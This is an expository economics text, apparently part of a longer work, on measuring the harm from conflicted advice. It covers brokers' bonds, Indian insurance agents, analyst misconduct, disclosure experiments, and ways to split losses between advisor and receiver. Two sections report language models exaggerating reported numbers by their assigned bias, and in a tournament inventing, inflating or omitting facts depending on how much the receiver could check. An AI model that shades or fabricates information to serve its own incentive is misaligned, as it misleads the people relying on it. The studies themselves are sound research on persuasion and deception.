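Some commissions pay for advice that would not otherwise exist. At q = 0.5, the advisor collects an average of 1.40 per product and the buyer ends up 1 better off than without advice. If a ban on commissions drove the advisor out of business, the buyer would lose that 1. If the buyer could instead pay the same 1.40 as a fee for honest advice, they would keep 2.60. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, quote a 1906 magazine article on American life insurance: "The company that employs no agents does no business."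 They also cite theoretical work by Inderst and Ottaviani in which producers pay commissions so that advisors will make the effort to learn which product suits which customer.

### Who gains when advisors can write freely

Laboratory experiments can measure both sides' payoffs exactly because the experimenter sets them. In *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, Minozzi and Woon (2025) used these payoffs to see who benefits when senders can write what they like. Most earlier experiments had allowed senders only to choose a number.

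They recruited 74 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, in October 2017. In each round, a sender saw a target, a random whole number from −100 to 100, and sent one message to a receiver, who then chose a number in the same range. The receiver earned 320 points minus the distance between that choice and the target. The sender earned 320 points minus the distance between the choice and the target plus 80 in the first 15 rounds, or the target plus 40 in the next 15. One randomly selected round counted for payment, at $1 per 20 points. In three of the six sessions, senders picked a number on a slider, and in the other three they typed into an open text box.

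The estimated effects of text on earnings were as follows:

| Gap between the two sides' preferred numbers | Sender's gain | Receiver's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | $1.16 | $0.14 |
| 40 | $0.38 | $0.39 |

Only the $1.16 was statistically distinguishable from zero. The senders' gain from the richer language did not come at the receivers' expense, at least on average. This differs from models where senders take advantage of credulous receivers to reach their preferred outcome.

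For example, suppose the target is 0 and the sender wants 80. If the receiver chooses −30, the choice is 30 away from the receiver's best number and 110 away from the sender's. If the receiver chooses 30 instead, the choice is still 30 away from the receiver's best number but only 50 away from the sender's, so the sender gains 60 points and the receiver loses none. When the choice moves within the range from 0 to 80, however, one side loses each point that the other gains. With the larger gap, text raised the share of choices in this range by about 17 percentage points, from roughly 45%.

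With a gap of 80, a receiver who ignored every message and always chose 0 would earn $13.49 on average, and the sender would earn $11.90. The estimated averages in the sessions with numeric messages were about the same, at $13.50 for receivers and $11.83 for senders. In the sessions with text messages, receivers earned barely more than the no-advice payoff, while senders earned well above theirs.

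Text messages that included a number were also more informative than slider messages. With the larger gap, the numbers senders typed rose by about 0.63 for each one-point rise in the target, compared with 0.16 for the numbers they picked on the slider. This comparison leaves out senders who chose to be vague or to write something irrelevant, such as "Rainy days are not fun." Receivers did better after messages that mentioned honesty, but senders did not. Minozzi and Woon did not assign these tactics at random, so the senders who mentioned honesty may have differed in other ways.

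The estimate for receivers has a standard error of $0.33, so an average loss of $0.50 is still possible. There were only three sessions of each kind, and the larger gap always came first.

### Bonds with a better twin

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely see what the advisor earned from a particular recommendation. *Brokers versus Retail Investors* (Egan, 2019) studies a market where they can, because the bank that issues each investment pays the broker's fee and must disclose it. The investments are one-year reverse convertible bonds, which American and foreign banks issued in the United States from 2008 to 2012 and sold to individual investors through brokers. These bonds pay fixed interest, but if the price of a particular company's shares falls far enough, the investor gets back shares instead of the original sum. Banks often issued two such bonds on the same day that were identical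 except that one paid more interest, which made the other a dominated option.

An earlier draft, Egan (2014), in *Brokers vs. Retail Investors*, describes a pair that JPMorgan Chase issued on June 30, 2008, both linked to Microsoft's share price. One paid 11.25% interest and the other 9%. Investors bought more than ten times as much of the worse bond. For each $10,000 invested, the account is:

| | Better bond | Worse bond | Difference |
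|---|---|---|---|
| Interest to the investor | $1,125 | $900 | −$225 |
| Fee to the broker | $215 | $309 | +$94 |
| Total cost to the bank | $1,340 | $1,209 | −$131 |

The broker received 42% of the investor's loss and the bank kept the other 58%. Their combined gain equaled the investor's loss because the two bonds were otherwise the same.

Across all the pairs in the draft, the better bond paid 1.60 percentage points more interest on average, the worse bond paid the broker 1.12 points more, and investors bought 16% more of the worse bond. According to the published article, brokers typically earned twice as much for selling the worse bond.

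The 1.60 points measure the loss against owning the better twin. They don't show what investors would have earned with a different kind of broker, or none, because someone searching alone might also have found only the worse bond. Pairs were also uncommon: of the 3,066 bonds in the draft, 142 had a better or worse twin. Egan therefore built a model of the whole market, in which brokers choose which bonds to show and investors decide whether to buy or keep looking. A summary by the asset manager Alpha Architect (2020) gives the published estimates:

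- If investors searched at random without brokers, their annual returns would rise by 0.05 to 0.21 percentage points.
- If brokers always showed investors the best available bond, returns would rise by 0.95 to 1.20 points.

So the estimated harm from brokers is small if the alternative is no broker, and several times larger if the alternative is an honest one. The draft put the gain from honest brokers at only 0.81 points for nearly all investors, so the estimate is sensitive to the details of the model. Both versions hold the available bonds fixed, but Egan argues that banks would issue better bonds if brokers had to show the best ones, and investors would then gain more.

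The model also shows waste that a comparison of twins cannot. In the draft, the average investor loses the equivalent of $207 to time and delay when looking for a $10,000 investment. Honest brokers would reduce that cost by only about a tenth, because investors would still have to shop around.

Some brokers belong to the same company as the bank that issues the bond. *Financial Intermediaries and Agency Problems With and Without Vertical Incentives*, a later study of this market, estimates that these brokers will give up $1 of their own profit if it earns the issuer $1.25. An investigator who looked only at fees would miss part of their reason for recommending a bond.

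### Insurance agents who recommend the expensive policy

Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, measured advice directly by sending trained people, posing as customers, to life insurance agents in India. The main choice was between term insurance, which pays only if the customer dies within a set period, and whole life insurance, which combines cover with savings at a much higher price. In the 2013 draft, agents recommended whole life alone to 74% of those who asked for affordable cover against an early death, and term insurance alone to only 5%.

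Anagol and colleagues estimated the cost of following this advice by comparing a savings policy with term insurance plus a government savings certificate paying 8%. A ten-year savings policy from the insurer ICICI Prudential cost 15,140 rupees a year and paid 137,782 rupees at the end. Term insurance with about ten times as much cover cost 3,409 rupees a year. A customer who bought the term insurance and put the difference into the certificate would have 169,942 rupees after ten years, 23% more than the savings policy paid.

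Agents had a strong reason to prefer the savings policy. One bank that sold insurance capped first-year commissions at 35% of the premium for policies with savings and 25% for term insurance. If those caps applied to ICICI Prudential's premiums, an agent could earn 5,299 rupees in the first year from the savings policy and 852 from the term policy. Most of the difference comes from the savings policy's higher premium rather than its higher commission rate. Agents also earn commissions in later years, though smaller ones. The first-year gap of about 4,450 rupees is much smaller than the customer's eventual shortfall of 32,160, even before counting the missing cover.

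The rest may have gone partly to the insurer and partly to customers who kept up their payments. Customers who stopped paying within three years could lose everything they had put in, and Indian insurers passed some of their profits to the remaining policyholders as bonuses.

The calculation assumes that customers would save the difference. Someone who lacks the discipline to do so might do better with a policy that penalizes missed payments, though Anagol and colleagues point out that other Indian savings products offered similar discipline at higher returns. Their customers also told agents that they preferred to save in a bank. More seriously, the visits show only what agents recommended, not what real customers bought or would have done without an agent. About 90% of buyers used an agent, and some might otherwise have had no insurance. The draft says that the experiments do not measure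 this benefit.

One result shows that disclosed commissions can be a poor measure of harm. From July 2010, agents had to tell customers what they earned on policies linked to the stock market. They became much less likely to recommend those policies, but recommended whole life insurance instead, which paid higher commissions that they did not have to disclose. The visits took place before the regulator capped some commissions in 2012, so the incentives have since changed.

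### Losses that pass between investors

Misleading advice can also move money between people who never meet. If an analyst at an investment bank publicly praises a stock while privately doubting it, buyers may lose money to sellers, even though the analyst takes no part in the trade.

De Franco, Lu and Vasvari (2007), in *Wealth Transfer Effects of Analysts' Misleading Behavior*, studied 50 such cases from a legal settlement between US regulators and Wall Street banks. Investigators had found emails and other records showing that analysts misled the public between 1999 and 2002, allegedly to win investment-banking business. The researchers treated small trades as coming from individuals and large trades as coming from institutions such as pension funds. For each stock, they calculated each group's gain as

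Gain = sum over all days of (shares bought − shares sold that day) × (final price − that day's price).

If individuals buy a net 1,000 shares at $20, then a net 500 at $16, and the price ends at $10, their gain is 1,000 × (−10) + 500 × (−6) = −$13,000.

Individuals lost about $2.2 billion and institutions $845 million. Since both groups lost money, these figures don't establish the transfer from individuals to institutions that De Franco and colleagues infer. The formula counts only the side that initiated each trade, not the side that accepted the offer. Some of the money probably went to short sellers, who profit when a price falls. Short positions in these stocks rose by 1.7% of all shares, but barely changed in similar companies. When the researchers adjusted for company size, institutions' average result was indistinguishable from zero, while individuals still lost heavily.

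The calculation implicitly compares each group's results with what they would have been if the group had not changed its holdings during the period. This differs from what would have happened with honest analysts, whose reports would probably have lowered prices sooner, so existing shareholders would have borne losses that later buyers suffered instead. Some of the decline was also unrelated to analysts, since technology stocks were collapsing at the time. Adjusting for the overall market reduced individuals' loss only slightly, to $2.0 billion, but these companies did worse than the market for many reasons. Regulators had also picked extreme cases.

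The calculation leaves out the banks' own gain, in fees from the companies their analysts praised. *Conflict or Credibility* disputes that the conflict was harmful overall. It argues that favourable research helped companies convey good news that securities law made risky to state directly, and helped them get a better price for new shares. If so, a full account would have to include the companies and everyone who benefited from their investments.

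Later work gives more direct evidence about who benefits. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2022), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say "Buy" While Whispering "Sell"?*, studied cases in China where analysts told the public to buy a stock while fund managers connected to them sold it. These managers were more likely to vote for such analysts in a national competition. A record of commissions would not show this reward.

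### The $17 billion estimate for retirement savers

The best-known estimate of the total cost of conflicted advice is about $17 billion a year for American savers. It comes from *The Effects of Conflicted Investment Advice on Retirement Savings*, a February 2015 report by the US Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president. The Council calculated that individual retirement accounts held $1.7 trillion in products whose providers make payments that give advisors a conflict of interest. Drawing mainly on research about mutual funds, it concluded that conflicted advice lowers returns by about 1 percentage point a year, or $17 billion on $1.7 trillion.

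The harm is measured by comparing savers who receive conflicted advice with similar savers whose advisors have no conflict. The financial industry objected that an average across funds can misstate what investors earn, because investors may hold more money in the better funds. It also objected that savers would have to pay for advice in some other way. If an unconflicted advisor charged 0.6% a year, someone with $100,000 would avoid a $1,000 loss but pay $600, for a net gain of only $400. Critics also argued that savers with small accounts might lose access to advice and do worse alone.

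These last two objections concern the choice of comparison. The Council's figure could be right about the cost relative to free, honest advice and still be a poor forecast of what a ban on commissions would achieve. Applying results from mutual funds to other products was also speculative, though later research on variable annuities, a type of retirement product, is consistent with it. *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) found that sales of these annuities were four times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'.

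The $17 billion is also not an estimate of what advisors gained. According to research that Anagol and colleagues cite, funds sold through brokers did worse than other funds even before subtracting their higher fees. Investors did not pay that part of the shortfall as fees, though some of it may have gone to whoever traded against the funds.

It is also hard to find real advisors to use as the unconflicted comparison. A legal duty to put clients first does not guarantee that advice is free of conflicts. Boyson (2019), in *The worst of both worlds*, studied US firms registered as both brokers and investment advisers, which owe that duty to some of their clients. These firms appeared to charge more than independent advisers, and they put those clients' money into the same underperforming funds that they offered their brokerage customers. A study that used such firms as its unconflicted comparison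 would underestimate the harm conflicted advice does.

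## Dividing the loss between the advisor's messages and the receiver's response

A buyer who follows every recommendation from the advisor with q = 0.9 loses 1.4 per product, while a buyer who knew the quality of every product would earn 4. The gap of 5.4 has two parts:

- Information loss is the full-information payoff minus the best-response payoff, which here is 4 − 0 = 4. It comes from what the messages failed to convey, so no response to them could have avoided it.
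- Response loss is the best-response payoff minus the actual payoff, which here is 0 − (−1.4) = 1.4. A buyer who knew the advisor's strategy could have avoided it.

Response loss can grow when only the advisor changes, even though the names suggest that the advisor causes information loss and the buyer causes response loss. As q rises from 0 to two thirds, the follower's information loss rises from 0 to 4 and their response loss stays at 0. Above two thirds, the best responder buys nothing, so worse advice can't increase their loss. Raising q from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 1.2 per product to the follower's loss, all of it response loss, although the follower behaves the same way.

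### Crossing advisors with receivers

To see what each side contributes, an investigator can vary the advisor and the receiver separately:

1. Give a group of advisors the same information about the same products. Pay a randomly chosen half of them a commission on each sale and the rest a flat fee.
2. Record their messages.
3. Show each message to several receivers, deciding at random who sees which.
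4. For each group of advisors, estimate how often each kind of message goes with a good product, and compute what a best responder would earn.

The third step replays the same messages to different receivers. If each receiver had their own advisor, a receiver who did badly might have had worse advice. Receivers should also know the same things about both groups of advisors, because if only the paid advisors are labeled, the comparison will include receivers' reactions to the label.

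Replay works best when the advice is a single message. In a conversation, the advisor's second message depends on what the receiver said, so a recording no longer makes sense once a new receiver says something different. An investigator can replay the opening message, but after that can't separate the advisor's contribution to the loss from the receiver's as cleanly.

If there are only a few possible messages, researchers can instead ask each receiver in advance how they would respond to every one. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, did this in an experiment where senders wanted receivers to guess that a ball was red. They used the guesses a perfect Bayesian would make to measure the information sent, and the guesses participants actually made to measure the information received. If a sender tells the truth but the receiver ignores the message,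 the first measure is high and the second is zero.

In the product example, suppose that advisors on a flat fee are completely honest. The buyer's average payoffs are then:

| | Best responder | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Honest advisor | 4 | 4 |
| Paid advisor, q = 0.9 | 0 | −1.4 |

The loss of 5.4 is the difference between the top-left and bottom-right payoffs. We can get from one to the other in two ways. If we change the advisor first, the payoff falls from 4 to 0, and changing the receiver then lowers it to −1.4. If we change the receiver first, the payoff stays at 4, and changing the advisor then lowers it by the full 5.4.

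| | Loss assigned to the advisor | Loss assigned to credulity |
|---|---|---|
| Change the advisor first | 4 | 1.4 |
| Change the receiver first | 5.4 | 0 |
| Average of the two orders | 4.7 | 0.7 |

The two orders give results that differ by 1.4. This difference is an interaction, since it arises only when a paid advisor meets a follower. Following an honest advisor causes no loss, and a paid advisor causes a best responder to lose only 4, so the interaction can't be attributed to either party alone. Averaging the two orders, which gives what game theorists call the Shapley value, splits it equally. This split is a convention, and we can't determine from the data whether it is fair.

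Whether to change the advisor or the receiver first is a judgement, and the investigator should state which order they chose. Changing the advisor first holds the receiver to the standard of a perfect listener and counts any shortfall as credulity. That might suit a dispute between two professional traders. Changing the receiver first measures how much the receiver would have lost through their own habits with an honest advisor. That might suit a customer who was entitled to take the advice at face value. Whether this particular receiver should have known better is a separate question. If the investigator publishes all four payoffs, readers can redo the division in the other order.

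The interaction also affects predictions about remedies. Replacing the paid advisor with an honest one would reduce the follower's loss by 5.4 per product, and teaching the follower to respond perfectly would reduce it by 1.4. These add up to 6.8, more than the whole loss, because each remedy removes the interaction and the sum counts it twice.

For a buyer who distrusts all advisors and never buys, the interaction has the opposite sign. This buyer earns 0 with either advisor, which is 4 less than a best responder earns with an honest one. Starting from the honest advisor and the best responder, changing the advisor first attributes the whole loss of 4 to the advisor, while changing the receiver first attributes it all to distrust. Neither remedy helps on its own, because the distrustful buyer ignores even an honest advisor, and a best responder also earns 0 with the conflicted advisor when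 q is 0.9.

Some receivers respond badly to honest advice in other ways, such as counting the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that the more an AI's information overlaps with people's own, the less useful the AI's information is to them, even if they allow for the overlap correctly. A buyer who ignores the overlap could overreact to an honest advisor. Crossing the design would reveal this overreaction as a response loss in the row for honest advisors.

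### Why advisors exaggerate when some people believe them

Replaying messages holds the advisor's behaviour fixed, but outside an experiment advisors adapt to their audience. Two related papers derive what an advisor says to a mix of credulous listeners, who take messages literally, and sophisticated listeners, who know the advisor's strategy.

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, consider an advisor such as a stock analyst, who addresses a whole market and cares about its average response. Suppose that the true value is x, the analyst wants the average estimate to be x + b, and a fraction α of investors are credulous. In equilibrium, the analyst announces

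x + b/α.

For example, suppose a share is worth $50, the analyst wants the average estimate to be $56, and a quarter of investors are credulous. The analyst announces $50 + $6 / 0.25 = $74. Credulous investors believe it, while sophisticated ones subtract $24 and arrive at $50. The average estimate is 0.25 × $74 + 0.75 × $50 = $56, so the analyst has no reason to announce a different number.

If only a tenth of investors were credulous, the analyst would announce $110. The average overestimate across the market is $6 in both cases, but only the credulous investors overestimate, so each of them is further from the truth when there are fewer of them.

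The information loss is zero because anyone who knows the rule can recover the exact value from the forecast. All of the credulous investors' loss is therefore response loss, yet they would have lost nothing with an honest analyst. The whole loss comes from the interaction between the analyst's dishonesty and the investors' credulity, so the order in which we compare the two determines whether we assign all of it to the analyst or all of it to credulity.

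Kartik and colleagues use this result to explain why regulators might require "Chinese walls" between a bank's research and investment-banking divisions. If every investor were sophisticated, the conflict of interest would only make the bank's research less informative, and the bank would want to separate the divisions on its own. But when some investors are credulous, the bank gains by misleading them, so it may not separate the divisions voluntarily.

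However, inflated forecasts don't prove that anyone is credulous. The same paper shows that an advisor who is averse to lying will exaggerate even when every receiver is sophisticated. The receivers then correct for the exaggeration, and nobody is misled. An investigator therefore has to observe the receivers to find out whether exaggeration harms them.

The analyst's formula also requires that there is no highest possible value. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, study the case where there is a highest value. Their advisor faces a single receiver, who is credulous with probability α. When the true state is low, the advisor still adds b/α to it. Near the top there isn't enough room to exaggerate that much, so the advisor sends the highest message, or one close to it, for a range of states. They cite an experiment by Cai and Wang in which senders with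 a large bias chose the highest available message 57% of the time.

Suppose the state is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and b is 0.12. The formulas in the paper imply these average squared errors:

| Chance that the receiver is credulous | Credulous receiver | Sophisticated receiver | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 0.3 | 0.118 | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.002 | 0.025 |
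| 1 | 0.013 | – | 0.013 |

The first row shows the most informative equilibrium with a fully strategic receiver, in which the advisor reveals only which of two ranges the number falls in. In the second row, the advisor adds 0.4 to any number below about 0.58 and announces 1 for the rest. A credulous receiver then has a larger error than the 0.083 they would have with no advice.

Ottaviani and Squintani prove that both kinds of receiver do better when credulity is more common. A receiver who is certain to be credulous does better than one who is certain to be sophisticated, with an error of 0.013 instead of 0.035. The credulous receiver in effect lets the advisor decide, and the advisor wants a number only 0.12 too high. A sophisticated receiver gets a vaguer message because the advisor can't gain by being precise.

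This limits what we can learn from replay about educating receivers. Suppose an investigator records messages meant for people who believe everything, then shows them to one person who can decode them. That person's error is 0.0001, compared with 0.0132 for the people who believed the messages, so almost all of the original loss is response loss. But if a campaign taught everyone to decode the messages, the advisor would adapt, and in the equilibrium above everyone's error would rise to 0.035. Response loss measures what one receiver would gain by responding better if the advisor didn't change how they send messages.

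Ottaviani and Squintani therefore warn that teaching people about biased advice could reduce the information they receive. They find no such side effect from reducing the advisor's bias. The prediction depends on which equilibrium people play. They show that equilibria in which the advisor reports only ranges can also survive when few receivers are credulous, although these require receivers to interpret unexpected messages in implausible ways.

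### Language models that add their bias to the truth

The language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested mostly reported the true number plus b, as the theory predicts for an advisor who expects to be believed. The resulting loss depends entirely on the reader. With b = 0.12, a calibrated reader, who has learned that the models add b, loses nothing, while a reader who takes the reports literally has an average squared error of 0.12² = 0.0144.

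If the literal reader can't choose a number above 1, the error is slightly smaller. For true numbers below 0.88, the squared error is still 0.0144. From 0.88 to 1, the reader chooses 1, and the squared error shrinks from 0.0144 to zero, averaging 0.0048. Overall, this gives

0.88 × 0.0144 + 0.12 × 0.0048 = 0.0132.

Crossing the two kinds of message with the two kinds of reader gives:

| Average squared error | Calibrated reader | Literal reader |
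|---|---|---|
| Reports the true number | 0 | 0 |
| Reports the true number plus 0.12 | 0 | 0.0132 |

As with the analyst, the whole loss comes from the interaction between the messages and the reader's response. A study that reported only information loss would find no harm in these messages. If it also reported response loss and attributed that to the reader, it would assign the reader the whole loss, even though the model's output contained a false statement.

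The exaggeration also determines who loses from the disagreement. When a calibrated reader chooses the true number, the model misses its target by 0.12, for a squared error of 0.0144. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found a median of 0.0163 in the main experiment. With a literal reader, the model would hit its target almost exactly, and the error would fall on the reader instead.

With a calibrated reader, switching to the vague messages of the equilibrium would raise the models' own average error to 0.0496. When the researchers told the models how many ranges the equilibrium had, the models' own losses rose in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

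The experiment had no human readers, but the researchers have published all the messages, so someone could test them on people. A person who discounts nothing would have the literal reader's error of 0.0132. People who subtract some amount less than 0.12 would have a smaller error, while people who suspect a larger exaggeration might have a bigger one.

### A tournament with models in both roles

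*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested five language models as both senders and receivers, pairing each model with all five, including itself. The sender knew 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and chose which to mention and whether to state them truthfully. The receiver could pay to check a few claims and then estimated every fact.

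This differs from pure cheap talk because each claim slightly reduced the sender's payoff, and the sender lost its reward for persuasion if a conclusive check exposed a false claim. The sender also gained from accurate estimates of some facts and from high estimates of others, so its interests partly matched the receiver's.

Each pair of models played 90 episodes spread over 15 versions of the game, and every pair faced the same hidden facts. The average results with 12 facts were as follows:

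| Model | Payoff as sender | Payoff as receiver | Accuracy as receiver | Cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast-Reasoning | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | −0.20 | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.33 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that better senders are mostly worse receivers. Kimi was the best sender but a poor receiver, and Gemini was the worst sender but a good receiver. But GPT-4.1-mini, the only one of the five models that doesn't reason before answering, did badly in both roles, and with it included, a model's rank as a sender barely predicts its rank as a receiver. Five models are too few to establish a trade-off, but they show that a model can be good at one role without being good at the other.

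The last two columns suggest that how well a receiver did here had little to do with resisting persuasion. A receiver's payoff was roughly its accuracy minus the cost of its checks. All five models were about equally accurate, so their payoffs differed almost entirely because they spent different amounts on checking. GPT-4.1-mini was about as accurate as Kimi but spent more than twice as much on checks. It may have needed the extra checks to avoid being misled, but we can't tell from the averages what it would have believed without them.

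A receiver's performance also depended on the sender. In the version with 24 facts, the researchers found no pairing in which each model was the best choice against the other. The best sender depended on the receiver, and vice versa. A single score for each model therefore doesn't show how its performance varied with the model it was paired with.

The senders also adapted to what the receiver could check. In matches with Grok as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver, Grok invented and exaggerated more when the researchers removed all checks and claim costs, and GPT-5-mini's estimates became less accurate. When the receiver could see the truth about anything the sender mentioned, Grok mostly stopped inventing facts and left out unfavourable ones instead.

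### The best response anyone was seen to make

The sender in this tournament could write almost anything, so Mahmud and colleagues could not compute a true best-response payoff. Instead, for each episode and sender, they took the highest payoff that any of the five receivers had earned and subtracted the payoff of the receiver they were assessing. They averaged this difference, the regret, over the episodes against each sender and reported each receiver's largest average. Averaged over the two game sizes, that figure ranged from 0.19 for GPT-5-mini to 0.86 for GPT-4.1-mini.

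Regret measured against a best-observed benchmark can overstate or understate the gap to a true best response. The benchmark misses any mistake that all the receivers share. In the product example with q = 0.9, suppose that every receiver in a tournament follows every recommendation. They all earn the same, so each has a regret of zero, although each could gain 1.4 per product by ignoring the advisor.

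Now suppose that one receiver follows every recommendation and another never buys. The follower does better on each good product, earning 10, while the receiver who never buys does at least as well on each bad product, earning 0. Taking the higher payoff for each product gives an average of 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is the full-information payoff. Measured against this benchmark, the receiver who never buys has a regret of 4, even though nobody could have earned more on average from these messages. The regret arises because the benchmark picks the better receiver after each outcome is known, which treats lucky guesses as skill.

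The second problem gets worse as the number of receivers grows, because one of them is more likely to guess right by chance. An investigator can reduce it by choosing the best receiver for each kind of message in one set of episodes and calculating regret in another. Adding various simple rules, such as "never buy", would help with the first problem. Regret also changes when a new model joins the tournament, so figures from different tournaments aren't comparable.

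When results include only the worst sender for each receiver, one receiver's regret may come from its matches against Kimi and another's from its matches against Grok. The difference between the two figures then doesn't show how the receivers compare on the same messages.

In a follow-up, the researchers replayed the senders' original messages to Grok. This time they told it how often the most successful receivers had checked each kind of claim and limited how many checks it could make. Its average payoff rose by 0.8% in the smaller game and 6.5% in the larger one, mainly because it spent less on checks. The messages were the same, so the improvement came from the receiver's response. However, the guidance came from the same tournament, so new messages would be a stronger test. The senders also had no chance to respond, and a sender that knew Grok was checking less might have lied more.

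### Separating manipulation from honest error

So far, the honest advisor has known the quality of every product. When advisors can be wrong, as with the imperfect test earlier, the right way to detect manipulation is to compare the advisor with one who has the same knowledge but no incentive.

Suppose that advisors on a flat fee recommend all the good products but, through honest mistakes, also recommend 70% of the bad ones. On commission, the same advisors recommend 90% of the bad ones. The follower's average payoff is 4 with a perfectly informed honest advisor, −0.2 with a mistaken advisor on a flat fee, and −1.4 with a mistaken advisor on commission. Of the total loss of 5.4, honest error accounts for 4.2 and the commission for 1.2. A best responder would buy nothing from either of the mistaken advisors, so the commission would not lower their payoff.

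The two groups must have the same beliefs, so the investigator should assign commissions at random. In the market, people who believe in a product may be more likely to take a job selling it. Comparing commissioned salespeople with independent advisors would then mix the effect of the commission with a difference in beliefs.

In the language-model experiment, every model reported the true number exactly when b was 0, meaning that the model wanted the same number as the receiver. At b = 0.12, the models had the same information but typically reported a number 0.12 too high. The stated preference must therefore have caused the exaggeration, since the models could read and repeat the number. This doesn't establish that they intended to mislead anyone. The non-reasoning models, in particular, correctly answered only 39 of 60 questions about which numbers they and the receiver would want.

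Finding out what human advisors believe is much harder. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2018), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, inferred advisors' beliefs from how they invested their own money. The data came from two Canadian firms for 1999 to 2013 and covered 3,276 advisors with personal portfolios and about 488,000 clients. The advisors earned commissions on the funds they sold and had no legal duty to put clients first.

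The advisors bought much the same expensive funds for themselves:

| | Clients | Advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual fund expenses | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Share of assets in index or target-date funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Average past-year performance rank of funds bought | 60th percentile | 63rd percentile |

The last row shows a tendency to buy funds that have recently done well, which research has linked to poor results. After all fees, and counting the commissions advisors earned on their own purchases, both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than comparable market investments.

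Clients might have resembled their advisors because like-minded people had paired up. To test this, Linnainmaa and colleagues looked at clients whose advisor had died, retired or left the industry. Before these clients switched advisors, about 1% of their purchases coincided with a purchase by their future advisor. Afterwards, the share was more than four times as high, so the advisors were evidently influencing what their clients bought.

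An advisor might also buy a bad fund to persuade clients that it is good. Several findings count against this:

- Advisors who left the industry went on buying funds that were just as expensive for their type, although they no longer had clients to persuade.
- Advisors whose own portfolios were large compared with their clients' invested more like their clients, even though a pretence would have cost them more.
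- Advisors would have earned about 0.75 percentage points a year more if they had copied their clients' portfolios exactly. The funds they bought only for themselves were worse than the ones they recommended.

Many of these advisors seem to have believed in what they were selling, and their beliefs made a substantial difference to clients. Clients of advisors whose own portfolios had returns before fees in the top tenth earned 1.6 percentage points a year more than clients of advisors in the bottom tenth.

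An advisor's willingness to buy a product is therefore weak evidence that the product is good. It is better evidence about the advisor's motive, and in some markets advisors' own choices differ from their advice. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite research by Levitt and Syverson on estate agents, who leave their own homes on the market for longer than their clients' and sell them for more. The agents evidently know that waiting brings a higher price, but they advise their clients differently.

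The Canadian results don't show that commissions were harmless. *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), an earlier version of the study, reports that advisors sometimes made trades that served only their own interests. Commissions could also affect clients without changing any advisor's beliefs, by attracting people who sincerely favour expensive funds or leading firms to hire them. The researchers doubt that hiring explains their results, because these advisors were closer to franchisees than employees and the firms did little to select them. But advisors who favoured expensive funds might still have been more likely to stay in business, since that requires enough commission income.

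An advisor's sincere mistake costs the client as much as deliberately bad advice, but the two need different remedies. Banning commissions would not help clients whose advisors would recommend the same funds anyway. Better training or stricter licensing might help them, though Linnainmaa and colleagues point out that a regulator would then have to define good advice, which would limit investors' choices and could make advice more expensive.

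## Judging whether the receiver's trust was unreasonable

A buyer who follows the advisor with q = 0.9 has a response loss of 1.4 per product, because a buyer who knew q would decline everything and lose nothing. But the buyer may have had no way of knowing q. Suppose that nine in ten advisors recommend 20% of bad products, the tenth recommends 90%, and a new customer can't tell them apart. Following recommendations then earns an average of 0.9 × 2.8 + 0.1 × (−1.4) = 2.38 per product, so it is the right policy for a new customer. Customers who get the tenth advisor lose money and have a response loss, but they were not credulous to follow the recommendations.

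An investigator who calls a response loss credulity has to show that the receiver had evidence against the advisor and gave it too little weight. The evidence might be a disclosure, knowledge of how honest such advisors usually are, or the receiver's own experience with this one.

### What the receiver was told

Many laws require advisors to disclose conflicts of interest so that customers can discount the advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether this works, using jars of coins (details are in Cain's dissertation of the same name). Receivers saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned up to $5 for an accurate estimate of its value. Advisors examined the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Some advisors earned more when the receiver was accurate, while others earned more, up to $5.50, the further the receiver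 overestimated. Some receivers whose advisor was paid for overestimates saw a notice disclosing this in large bold type, directly under the advice.

The 147 students produced these averages:

| | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Receiver's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of receiver's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
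| Receiver's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Advisor's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the advisors' suggestions by $4.00. Receivers also became more sceptical, but not enough to offset the increase. Their average estimate was $3.35 below the average suggestion when the conflict was hidden and $6.02 below when it was disclosed, a difference of only $2.67. With disclosure, receivers earned 21% less and advisors earned 24% more. Neither change in pay quite reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, though the increase in receivers' errors did.

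*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined two reasons why advisors might exaggerate more when the receiver has been warned. They may expect the receiver to discount what they say, or the warning may make them feel freer to mislead.

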